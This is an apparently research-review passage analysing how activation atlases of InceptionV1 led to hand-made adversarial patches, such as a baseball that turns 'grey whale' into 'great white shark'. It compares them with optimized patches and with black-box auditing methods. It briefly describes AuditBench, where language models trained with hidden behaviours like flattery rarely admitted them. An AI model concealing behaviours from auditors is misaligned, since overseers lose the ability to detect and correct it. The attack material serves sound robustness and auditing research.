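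The researchers said this afterwards, and they published no dated notes or predictions to support it. Their account hardly needs support for the locomotive and the baseball, because someone listing things that might lead a classifier to label an image "scuba diver" would be unlikely to think of a steam locomotive. But anyone wondering how a network tells a wok from a frying pan might well think of noodles, so in that case the claim that the atlas came first depends mostly on Carter's word. There is no particular reason to doubt it.

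Carter and colleagues acknowledge that some comparisons reveal no patches of this sort and that pasting in the thing an icon resembles sometimes has no effect. But they do not say how many comparisons they looked at, how many odd icons they followed up or how many patches failed. The published cases therefore don't show whether a patient reader could expect to find flaws like these regularly, as three finds in five comparisons would suggest, or only after a long search and with a little luck, as three in 500 would suggest.

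The researchers also don't explain why they chose these pairs of classes. People find the two things in each pair similar, so human judgement had narrowed the search before anyone read the map. The baseball is the exception, because it also appears in the atlas for the single class "great white shark". An auditor could have found it by going through 1,000 class atlases, which is tedious but possible, without guessing which of the 499,500 pairs to compare.

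Carter and colleagues wrote that a different approach would most likely work better than the atlas for finding such patches systematically.

### Seeing things that are not there

WIRED reports that Carter took some of the blurred icons to his daughter's second-grade class and was delighted when the children quickly decided that one blob was a dog's ear. Their agreement shows that people can interpret the icon, but not that their interpretation is correct, since people can also agree that an image looks like something it doesn't represent.

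This is the danger behind Olah's worry about fooling oneself. According to the WIRED article, researchers may impose visual concepts that are familiar to them, or settle for an easy explanation because it makes sense. The article also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who objected to relying on explanations of AI decisions. He said that asking AI systems for an explanation means "forcing them to make up a story". Reading an atlas doesn't involve asking the network to explain itself, but the reader can still invent an explanation.

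Attribution gives some protection against misreading because it comes from a calculation, not from someone's interpretation of a picture. A person saw something round and metallic, and the calculation produced the label "steam locomotive". But the calculation is only an approximation at most layers, and each cell's label comes from an average.

Pasting in a patch is a better check. A real baseball should excite the detector and raise the shark's logit if the reader has understood the icon, but not if the resemblance to a baseball exists only in the reader's mind. The test uses an ordinary photograph of a ball and runs the whole network, so a blurry icon or an approximate attribution can't produce a false success.

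However, a patch might also change the network's answer from whale to shark just by hiding enough of the whale. Carter and colleagues therefore compared their patches with patches of random noise. If noise changed the answer as often as a baseball did, the baseball's appearance would not matter.

A successful test confirms that baseballs count as evidence for sharks, but not why they do. The researchers suggest that stitching looks like teeth and gums, but the detector also supported other kinds of ball, so a round outline may also matter. Pasting in a plain white ball, and then a strip of stitching with no ball, would help separate these possibilities. The explanation involving the locomotive's metal curves needs a similar check, because the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result.

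One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued in an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire that he and others had misread the evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI …*, he now thinks cats' faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

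These extra cases support the new interpretation with evidence beyond the picture, because a neuron that only combined cats with cars would not be expected to respond to flames. Cammarata calls the interpretation a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was not persuaded. He said that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still looked to him like mixtures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work solid but overstated in some ways.

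If he is right about neurons of this kind, "multi-use" may be a misleading name for the baseball detector, because it may detect only a particular pattern of red and white. The baseball would fool the classifier either way, but an auditor who had identified the pattern could work out what else might activate the detector and test those things. If the detector instead responded to unrelated things, knowing about the baseball would not help the auditor find the others.

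## How often did the hand-made patches fool the classifier?

Each worked example used a single photograph. In his post for Google, Carter (2019) claimed only that the baseball could switch the classification of "a particular image". The researchers also ran a larger test of how often such patches work.

### Two in five

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a test of ten patches, including the one from the worked example, on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs. The heading, "Testing dozens of patches on thousands of images", implies one such test for each of the three pairs of classes, which would make 30 patches and 3,000 photographs. If every patch went into every photograph of its class, there would be 30,000 altered images.

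The patches made the classifier answer with the target class, such as "great white shark", in about two images in five. The rate rose to about one in two when the researchers used the most effective patch size and whichever of the four corners worked best. The article's text gives only these two rounded rates, but a chart shows the results for each patch.

VentureBeat reported that the 1,000 photographs came from the target class, which in the baseball test would mean sharks. This is almost certainly a mistake, because a patch cannot change the classifier's answer to "great white shark" if that is already its answer. Carter and colleagues write of "the class in question", which makes sense only if it means the class of the original photograph, such as "grey whale".

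OpenAI also reported that noodles in the corner fooled the model 45% of the time, and that some patches based on multi-use features did so up to 93% of the time. If one patch in ten reached 93% and the average was 40%, the other nine would average about 34%, so success rates must have varied a good deal between patches.

The two sets of figures don't quite match. If the noodles succeeded 45% of the time and the other patches usually did better, as Olah and Schubert implied, the overall rate should be above 45%, closer to one in two than to two in five. OpenAI's figures may therefore come from the test with the best corner and size, or from the best individual patches. OpenAI also doesn't say whether "fool" means the classifier answered "wok" or gave any wrong answer.

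### Why the best corner helped so little

Choosing the corner should help a great deal if luck decides whether a patch works. Suppose a patch has a 40% chance of success in each corner, and its success in one corner has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one corner works is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^4 \approx 0.87$$

The researchers did not publish this calculation, which assumes that the two-in-five rate is for a patch in one fixed corner. The actual rate was only about 50%, even though the researchers could choose the patch's size as well as its corner. So a patch that failed in one corner must usually have failed in the others too.

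The table compares three invented patterns, where a "case" is one patch with one photograph.

| Pattern | Success in one corner | Success in the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Every corner has a separate 40% chance | 40% | 87% |
| 40% of cases succeed in every corner, the rest in none | 40% | 40% |
| Half of cases have an 80% chance in each corner, the rest have none | 40% | 50% |

The last pattern matches the published rates. It could arise because a patch fools the classifier anywhere on some photographs and nowhere on others, or because some patches work on nearly every photograph and others on hardly any. OpenAI's figure of 93% suggests that differences between patches explain at least part of the pattern, but the overall rates aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

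The structure of InceptionV1 also suggests that which corner the patch is in should matter little. The network averages all positions just before the logits, so a given vector at that stage adds the same amount to the shark's logit at the top left as at the bottom right. The corner can still matter because of what the patch hides, or because earlier layers combine the patch with whatever is beside it.

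The classifier's initial confidence probably matters more. In the invented whale example from the previous section, the patch closes about 5.5 points of the gap between "grey whale" and "great white shark" before "baseball" overtakes "great white shark". If "grey whale" starts further ahead than that, the answer changes from "grey whale" to "baseball" as the patch grows, and no patch size produces "great white shark".

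A lead of 5.5 points means the classifier assigns the whale about 250 times the shark's probability. A clear photograph of a whale could easily have a lead that large. This may be why, for about half of the images, the classifier kept its original answer or changed to some other class, even with the best corner and size.

### What noise can and cannot rule out

Patches of random noise are a good way to check whether a patch works just by hiding part of the photograph, because they cover the same area without adding a recognisable object. The article's text does not give their success rate.

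But besides its stitching, a baseball has an outline, a smooth surface and a colour of its own, which noise lacks but a teapot or an orange also has. Any of these objects might push some whale photographs towards "great white shark", if that is the classifier's most likely answer when a photograph is altered. The researchers did not report pasting in randomly chosen objects. A 40% rate for the baseball would strongly support their reading of the atlas if a teapot worked on only 5% of the photographs, but the atlas would have contributed very little if the teapot worked on 35%.

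The test also needs a correction for photographs that the classifier mislabels without a patch. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) made this correction when they later automated the search for such patches in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. They subtracted the share of photographs that received the target label without a patch from the share that received it with one. Carter and colleagues do not say whether they excluded photographs that the network already labelled as the target class. This could matter for whales and sharks, or for woks and frying pans, because the classifier is more likely to confuse them even without a patch.

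Casper and colleagues also compared their patches with natural pictures cut from the centre of photographs of the target class. They found that 10.4% of these cut-outs worked on at least half of the photographs they tried, compared with 6.9% of the patches their program had selected. The cut-outs had an advantage because the program had to avoid pictures that the network associated closely with the target class. A classifier that answers "great white shark" when someone pastes part of a shark beside a whale has hardly made a mistake. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a flaw unless the classifier should not treat the pasted object as a sign of the target class.

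### Familiar photographs and similar classes

The 1,000 photographs came from the training set, so the network had learned from them with their correct labels. It was probably more confident about them than it would be about new photographs, which would make its classifications harder to change. If so, the patches would fool the network more often on new photographs than they did in the test.

Training photographs had the practical advantage of being plentiful. ImageNet's validation set, which developers set aside to check a trained network, has only 50 photographs per class. If a patch's true success rate were 40%, the rate measured on a random sample of 50 photographs would usually be within about 14 percentage points of that, compared with about three points for a sample of 1,000.

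Testing a patch on more photographs gives a better estimate of how often it fools the classifier, but doesn't show how well the method would work with other patches, networks or pairs of classes. The researchers tested only InceptionV1. Another network trained on ImageNet might well associate noodles with woks, because it would learn from the same photographs. There is less reason to expect it to use one detector for baseballs and sharks' mouths, since that depends on how features happened to be divided among the network's detectors.

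Fooling the classifier was also easier because each of the three pairs consisted of similar classes. Casper and colleagues observe that copy/paste attacks, their name for pasting one natural image into another to cause an error, are much easier when the two classes are related. They also tried to make a classifier mistake photographs of clothing for traffic-related objects, such as an apron for a fire engine, but only one of their 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs. The rate of two in five therefore applies to classes that are easy to confuse, and would probably be much lower for two classes picked at random.

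### The missing denominator

The two-in-five figure for similar classes measures how well the patches worked after the researchers had chosen them. It is not the chance that reading an atlas will lead someone to a flaw. Carter and colleagues admit that some comparisons and icons led nowhere, but they do not say how many they tried.

They also do not say how they chose the other nine patches in each set. The test shows the effect of an ordinary picture of noodles if they used the first nine suitable ones they found, but the effect of the best pictures if they tried 50 and kept the most effective. Casper and colleagues also tested more patches than they kept, but they reported that they selected ten from 300 candidates for each attack. They applied the same ratio to the cut-outs so that selection would not give the patches an unfair advantage.

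*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) reports one later failure, with a different pair of classes. The researchers wanted a natural patch that would make a classifier label Indian elephants as African elephants, but they found no evidence that feature visualization, the technique that produces an atlas's icons, could suggest a useful one. Their own method first computed patches that worked across photographs of Indian elephants, and then a person looked for natural objects that resembled those patches. They suspected that this method did better because it took the photographs into account.

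The two elephant classes are similar, as were all three pairs in the atlas work, so the approach might have been expected to work here. But one miss does not establish a hit rate either. To estimate the hit rate, a researcher could choose 100 pairs of similar classes at random and make an atlas comparison for each. Before testing anything, the researcher would record which icon looked wrong and which object to paste. The atlas's hit rate would be the share of pairs for which the object worked on new photographs and worked better than an unrelated object.

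### Patches computed by an algorithm

Carter and colleagues wrote that optimized adversarial patches are "far more effective" than theirs. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had shown how to compute one that works on almost any photograph. Their method looks for the patch

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t)\right)\right]$$

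Here $A(p,x,l,t)$ is photograph $x$ with patch $p$ pasted in at location $l$ after being rotated or resized by the transformation $t$. The target class is $\hat{y}$, for example "toaster", and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random photographs, transformations and locations. Making the patch doesn't require anyone to know what the network has learned. The program pastes the current patch into some photographs, calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the probability of "toaster", and adjusts the pixels to raise that probability. It then repeats this with other photographs and locations.

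The two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | Hand-made patches (2019) | Optimized patches (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the patch | A person chooses a natural picture after reading the atlas | A program computes the pixels |
| Photographs | 1,000 training photographs of one class | 400 random test photographs for each patch size |
| Location | A corner | Random |
| Networks | InceptionV1 | Five ImageNet classifiers, including Inception v3 |
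| Comparison patch | Random noise | A picture of a real toaster |

Brown and his colleagues' notebook, *Code from Adversarial Patch*, tests patches covering 1% to 50% of the image and counts a success only if the target class ranks first. The researchers plotted the success rates as curves and concluded that their patches were far more effective than the picture of a toaster. They also optimized a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. In a physical demonstration, one of the networks classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed patch on the table, the network's classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

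*LaVAN* (2018) describes computed patches that covered no more than 2% of the image and none of the main object, yet fooled Inception v3 at very high rates. These patches hid almost nothing, so they must have worked by adding evidence. In *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019) computed patches for ten randomly chosen target classes and tested them at random locations in photographs that the program had not used to compute them. Their patches performed about as well as those made with Brown's method, and both did better than a pasted photograph of the target class.

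*Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) reports results for InceptionV1, the architecture used for the atlas. The researchers computed patches using Inception v3, a later version of the network, and the patches succeeded on that version 99.58% of the time. The same patches succeeded 99.25% of the time on InceptionV1, which the researchers had not used to make them. But the program made each patch for one particular photograph, and there were only 100 photographs. It is harder to make one picture of a baseball work on 1,000 different photographs of whales, so these rates are not directly comparable with two in five.

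Part of the gap arises because a picture of a baseball, if enlarged enough, makes the classifier answer "baseball", while a patch computed for "toaster" generally works better as it gets larger. Brown and colleagues suggest a further reason. A classifier must give one label to a photograph that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick out the most prominent one, and a program can compute a patch that is more prominent to the network than any real object.

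### A weaker attack that people can explain

Carter and colleagues found their patches interesting because people had designed them from an understanding of the model, and because the patches seemed to attack it "at a higher level of abstraction". They did not think the patches mattered because of their strength. Olah told WIRED he was excited that people could learn enough about a network's inner workings to interfere with it.

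A good reason to test an atlas with a hand-made patch is that an optimized patch, though it proves someone can fool the classifier, may give a person little idea of what the network has learned. Brown and colleagues disguised one of their patches as a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its power to make the classifier output "toaster". A person looking at it would have no reason to connect it with toasters.

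Casper and colleagues point out that computed patches can mislead even when they resemble something familiar. Without further tests, it is unclear whether the network is responding to the resemblance or to a pixel pattern that people do not notice. An ordinary picture of a baseball has no pattern computed to fool the network, so if several different baseball pictures all make the classifier output "great white shark", the cause is probably something baseballs have in common, which a person can look for.

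## Could the flaws have been found without looking inside?

The patch tests confirmed flaws that the atlas had suggested, but they did not show that anyone needed an atlas to find those flaws, as the third of the five conditions requires. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares the hand-made patches only with patches of random noise. Carter and colleagues did not report counting what appears in the training photographs, pasting in objects that the atlas had not suggested, or asking people to guess at patches without seeing the atlas. These simpler methods would probably have worked better for some flaws than for others.

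### Counting noodles

If noodles appear with woks more often than with frying pans, anyone can see this in the training photographs. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 photographs for most classes, so one person could count the ones with noodles in both classes in a few hours.

The count would even predict how much noodles ought to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noodles appear in 20% of the wok photographs and 3% of the frying-pan photographs. A classifier that used this correlation in proportion to its strength would add

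$$\ln\frac{0.20}{0.03} \approx 1.9$$

points to the logit of "wok" relative to "frying pan" whenever it detected noodles. The real network might add more or less than this, or nothing at all.

When Carter and colleagues suspected that the uniform skin colour in the atlas came from the training data, they pointed readers to the ImageNet website, where people could browse the photographs of a class. So they knew that the photographs were easy to check, and they could have checked the photographs of woks in the same way.

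Someone still has to think of counting noodles, but that takes little imagination. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, mention in passing that any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food. An auditor can also avoid guessing by listing everything that is common in a class. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, had a program caption 100 training photographs per class and kept the most frequent informative words. If noodles are as common in wok photographs as the atlas researchers suspected, they would be on the list for "wok".

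An auditor listing objects that often appear with woks would include noodles, but perhaps also hobs, spatulas, vegetables and steam. To find out which of these the network relies on, the auditor would have to paste each one into photographs of frying pans. The atlas's attribution already indicates that noodles count towards "wok", so looking inside probably saved some testing but was not essential for finding this flaw.

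### No photograph links a baseball to a shark

Counting would not have revealed the other two flaws, because they come from shared detectors and not from an imbalance in the training photographs.

An auditor might, however, have found the flaws from the network's outputs alone. Baseballs, steam locomotives and carbonara all have ImageNet classes, which is how the atlas could label the icons with those names. The auditor could therefore go through the same 1,000 classes.

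An auditor could run the training photographs through the classifier and average the logits for each class of photograph. If the average score for "great white shark" were much higher for baseball photographs than for photographs of oranges or teapots, the auditor would have a reason to paste a baseball beside a whale. This takes little more computation than the first step of making an atlas, which also involves running a million photographs through the network. But it could miss a flaw that depends on the surroundings. The classifier may treat the locomotive's metal as an air tank only when there is water around it, and photographs of railways would not reveal this.

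Pasting the objects in directly would deal with that problem. An auditor who pasted one picture from each of the 1,000 classes into each of 50 photographs of grey whales would need 50,000 classifications. Repeating the test with photographs from every class would take 50 million, or about 14 hours on a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second. A person would then have to decide which changes of answer were mistakes, since a pasted picture of a shark ought to count towards "great white shark".

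Nobody in 2019 reported trying either method on InceptionV1, so it is unclear whether the baseball would have stood out among the results. Still, "no one would have thought of a baseball" is a weaker argument for the atlas than it sounds, because a program can try one without anyone thinking of it. The atlas also suggested that the baseball works because one detector responds to both stitching and teeth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, grants that methods using only a model's inputs and outputs perform well, but says that they do not reveal why a failure occurs, which components are responsible or how to improve the system.

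### Generated icons or real photographs?

Even an auditor who looks inside the network may not need an atlas's generated icons, because a program can instead find and show the real photographs that activate a neuron most. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used InceptionV1 to test which kind of picture people learn more from.

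Ten people took part in the main experiment. In each trial, they saw nine pictures that excited a neuron strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the pictures were feature visualizations and 92% when they were real photographs. Guessing would give 50%. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs and were more confident. Borowski and colleagues had included the real photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them.

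A second experiment, with 23 people, included a condition closer to reading an atlas, where each cell has a single icon. When people saw just one picture that strongly excited the neuron, they were right about 65% of the time with a feature visualization and 73% with a photograph. Familiarity with this kind of network made no significant difference. In the first experiment, it also made little difference whether the researchers chose neurons that looked easy to interpret or picked them at random, which is evidence against the common suspicion that published visualizations are unrepresentative. Some participants found the generated images exhausting to understand.

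Real photographs may have had an advantage because the pictures people judged were also real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is mainly meant to show how a network treats natural inputs. That reply is fair for the hand-made patches, which were ordinary pictures of ordinary objects.

Predicting what happens after a change to the image is harder and more relevant, since pasting in a baseball is such a change. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly excited a neuron in InceptionV1 and covered part of each with a plain square. People saw two copies with the square in different places and had to choose which would excite the neuron more. Supporters of feature visualizations argue that they should help with this task because they isolate what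 excites the neuron. Photographs of dogs, by contrast, nearly always show eyes and faces together, so they may not reveal which of the two excites it.

The researchers recruited 323 people online and also did the task themselves. Each participant saw one kind of reference picture, or none.

| Reference pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | about 67% |
| Real photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of real and generated pictures | 66–67% |
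| None | 60% |

People did better with any kind of picture than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. Simply choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object was 63% accurate, without any reference pictures. The two researchers who knew the task best were only one to six percentage points more accurate than the online participants.

Neither study tested an atlas. Both used individual neurons, while an atlas icon shows a combination of neurons, which Carter and colleagues expected to be easier to understand. The second study also used only squares of one size, which cannot always cover exactly the part that matters. Still, the results suggest that readers often misinterpret icons. This matters less when guesses are easy to test, because a reader who is wrong about several icons can paste each guessed object into an image and keep the one that works.

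The studies also suggest an alternative design, in which each cell of the atlas would show small crops from the photographs whose activation vectors fall in it. If the layout had put baseballs and sharks' mouths together, the baseball cell would show photographs of both, and readers could see the connection without having to interpret an icon. This would still require access to the network's internals, because the program would choose the crops by their activation vectors. The evidence therefore counts against relying on generated icons alone, but leaves the case for the layout and the attributions largely unchanged.

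### Flaws the user does not suspect

Explanations are more useful for auditing if they reveal problems the auditor has not thought of. Researchers had often shown that an explanation could expose a known shortcut, such as a classifier recognising wolves by the snow behind them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can also expose a shortcut the user does not know about.

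They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A classifier counted as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it answer with the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

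- feature attribution, which makes a heat map of the parts of an image that affected the answer;
- TCAV, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user specifies;
- influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on an answer.

Heat maps usually marked the tag when it was in the image. But they also tended to mark it when the classifier was sound, so they could suggest a flaw that wasn't there. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not when they tested only for ordinary medical ones. The background blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

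The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model, and only some were warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings, with SmoothGrad as the heat-map method.

| Explanation | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
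|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered people's rating of the flawed classifier by one point, to 3. That rating is not a rejection, and people using influence functions also gave the sound classifier a 3. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected the flawed classifier.

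*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some of these explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a different way of scoring them, intended to allow comparisons between all types of explanation. The experiment with 200 participants was meant to test whether people can use a method to find a flaw, and a better score for the method would not by itself show that they can.

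Adebayo and colleagues did not test feature visualization or activation atlases, and they acknowledge that other methods may not fit their three groups. One reason for the failures they found does not apply to an atlas. A heat map can mark a hospital tag only if the user chooses an image that has one, and TCAV can test for a tag only if the user thinks of tags. An atlas samples the whole training set and doesn't require the user to name anything, so a common tag could appear as an icon even if no one suspected it.

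An atlas could still miss hospital tags, which are often near the edge of a photograph, because the atlas researchers avoided edges when they sampled activation vectors. Blur might well be visible, since Carter and colleagues found that plants became blurrier along a path across the plant region of their atlas. They thought this was a sensible way for the network to judge size, because close-up photographs of insects tend to have blurred foliage behind them. A reader might accept the same explanation even if the network were using blur as a shortcut.

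The same experiment would work for atlases. Researchers could give some participants an atlas of a flawed classifier, others an atlas of a sound one, and others only a page of training photographs, without telling anyone what to look for. The results would be much better evidence about auditing than three discoveries by the method's inventors.

### Tracing an error back to the training photographs

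Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace an error back to the training data. Their method finds the training images that most affected the classifier's answer to a test image, then marks the parts of those images that mattered.

For a test image and a training image, the program calculates how the network's weights would have to change to improve its answer to each. It compares the two directions of change:

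$$S = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. Learning from the training image also helps with the test image if $S$ is close to 1, but makes the answer to the test image worse if $S$ is negative. The program then calculates how $S$ would change with each pixel of the training image, which gives a heat map of that image.

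To check the maps, Bacha and George kept only the 20% of pixels in a training image that mattered most and gave a small network one more training step on the result. This reduced the loss on the test image by an average of 0.08 over 1,000 pairs of images, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels increased it by 0.08.

They then planted a flaw by training a classifier to distinguish sheep from cows, using training images of sheep with a red square in the bottom right corner. The classifier learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, mostly marked the sheep, because the test image had no square. The new method picked out training images of sheep with the square, and its heat maps marked the square.

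This improves on a heat map of the test image, but someone who looked through the training photographs of sheep would have noticed the red squares immediately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method finds flaws that looking at the data would miss. The method also requires access to the network's weights and an image that the classifier has already got wrong, so an auditor could have used it to find the baseball flaw only after somebody had pasted a baseball beside a whale.

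Heat maps could then help settle what kind of flaw the auditor had found. If they marked the teeth in photographs of sharks, that would support the idea of a shared detector. In photographs of woks, they should mark the noodles, which would be evidence of a spurious correlation in the training data.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Pando* (2026), a set of tests for interpretability methods, compares internal tools with questioning the model from outside and gives both the same budget. Without that comparison, a researcher may wrongly credit internal access for a finding that questioning would also have revealed. When models explained their own decisions truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as every internal method. Internal methods helped only when the explanations were missing or false, and even then most of them failed, though gradient-based attribution was an exception.

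This is mildly encouraging for the atlas, because InceptionV1 cannot explain its answers and the atlas's attributions also use gradients. But *Pando* did not test atlases.

*AuditBench* (2026) gives less support for looking inside. Researchers trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and gave an AI agent various tools for discovering them. The most successful tools helped the agent question the model from outside. In one group of models, the five tools that looked inside the model raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, but in another group the rate hardly changed. The models rarely acknowledged these behaviours, though some were apparent in their ordinary replies.

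Image classifiers output only labels and probabilities, so an auditor has much less to work with. Carnemolla and colleagues developed UNBOX to see how much those probabilities reveal. The program generates an image from a short text description and records the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen class. A language model then revises the description to raise the probability, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. The result is a list of five words associated with the class.

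The researchers compared UNBOX with three methods that use a network's weights, on 30 ImageNet classes and two networks. The table shows how similar each method's words are to the true name of the class.

| Method | What it uses | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and photographs | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | Weights and photographs | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 |
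| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Random words | Nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX did well without any internal access, although WWW's words matched real photographs of the class better on both networks. A test with Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background tends to go with the type of bird, is more relevant, because finding words close to "wok" for the class "wok" doesn't reveal a flaw. The search produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds, which are the kinds of background that mislead classifiers trained on this set.

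A search like this might well find noodles for "wok". It would be less likely to find a baseball for "great white shark", because descriptions of actual sharks would score higher and fill the list. The search is also slow. Each step took about 15 seconds on two powerful processors, so 1,000 steps for one class take just over four hours, and all 1,000 ImageNet classes could take nearly six months if the search never stopped early.

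### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Looking inside might still have an advantage if it revealed how a network treats inputs that no test set contains. But the atlas depends on a sample of photographs. Rohin Shah saw this as a strength because people can make sense of what a network does with ordinary images. Casper and colleagues consider it a serious weakness, arguing that tools tied to a dataset "cannot help to identify failures that are not present in some readily available dataset", and that someone who already has the data may do as well by examining how the network handles it. They also note that people have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs with interpretability tools.

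The three patches are a partial counterexample to this argument. ImageNet very probably contains no photograph of a grey whale with a baseball beside it, yet the atlas led people to discover that such an image fools the network. This was possible because the sample contained baseballs and sharks separately, and a person thought of putting a baseball beside a whale. So a tool tied to a dataset can lead people to failures outside it, provided the dataset contains the parts of the images that cause them.

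Shah's argument also needs a qualification, because an auditor can't ignore unusual inputs. The icons were readable because they showed familiar things, as he would expect, but the classifier failed on composite pictures that nobody would find in an ordinary collection. Shah was probably thinking of images that resemble noise, and a whale with a baseball is much closer to an ordinary photograph than those are.

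Casper and colleagues' objection holds for objects that are entirely missing from the sample. In one of their tests, they trained a network to answer "bullfrog" whenever a particular smiley emoji appeared in a picture. An atlas made from ordinary ImageNet photographs would probably contain nothing like that emoji, so even a careful reader would miss the flaw.

An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing a better sample. Carter and colleagues advise taking the photographs from the same source as the images of interest, and suggest that an atlas made from a different dataset could show what that dataset contains. A hospital could make an atlas from its own scans before using a classifier trained elsewhere, and might notice a tag or a type of scanner that the original data lacked. The atlas would not protect the hospital against someone who deliberately fed the classifier an object found in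 neither the hospital's scans nor the original data.

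## Has the search for such patches been automated and tested?

To make the 2019 patches, a person had to choose two classes, notice an odd icon and think of an object to paste. Researchers have since automated much of this work. They have also planted flaws in networks to measure how many a search would miss.

### From a description of a neuron to a patch

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with short formulas instead of pictures. They studied a network that sorts photographs into kinds of scene, such as "corridor" and "clean room", and looked at the 512 neurons in its last layer before the scores. They used photographs in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as "water" or "blue". For each neuron, a program marked the 0.5% of pixels where the neuron fired most strongly and looked for the concept that best matched them,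 using the score

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the neuron's area and the concept's}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

If a neuron fires on 100 pixels, water covers 150, and 50 are in both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

One concept rarely describes a neuron well, so the program combined concepts with AND, OR and NOT. At each step it extended its ten best formulas by one concept and kept the ten best results. One neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, a large improvement but still a loose match. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random neurons and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated things.

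To turn a formula into an attack, Mu and Andreas used the weights that connect each neuron in this layer directly to each class. One of the neurons that contributed most to "clean room" also detected ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks trained on the same photographs did not make this mistake, so it was probably peculiar to the one they had examined. Another attack worked on many of the networks. A neuron for water that isn't blue supported "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto". They took this as a sign of bias in the training photographs.

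They called these altered images "copy-paste" examples, a name still used for similar attacks. They also varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. Pasting in the igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small, but pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. They did not give a success rate over many photographs.

The method also worked on text. Mu and Andreas examined a network that classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", which pushed the output towards "contradiction". The network then wrongly classified "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as contradicting a sentence about three women preparing a meal.

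A formula can contain only concepts that someone has labelled. Mu and Andreas warn that a missing explanation does not prove that a network lacks a concept or a bias. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) adds that the formulas cover only a neuron's highest activations, so they omit anything that activates it moderately. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search may miss the best formula. According to *CoSy* (2024), the method mainly suits convolutional networks, the family that includes InceptionV1.

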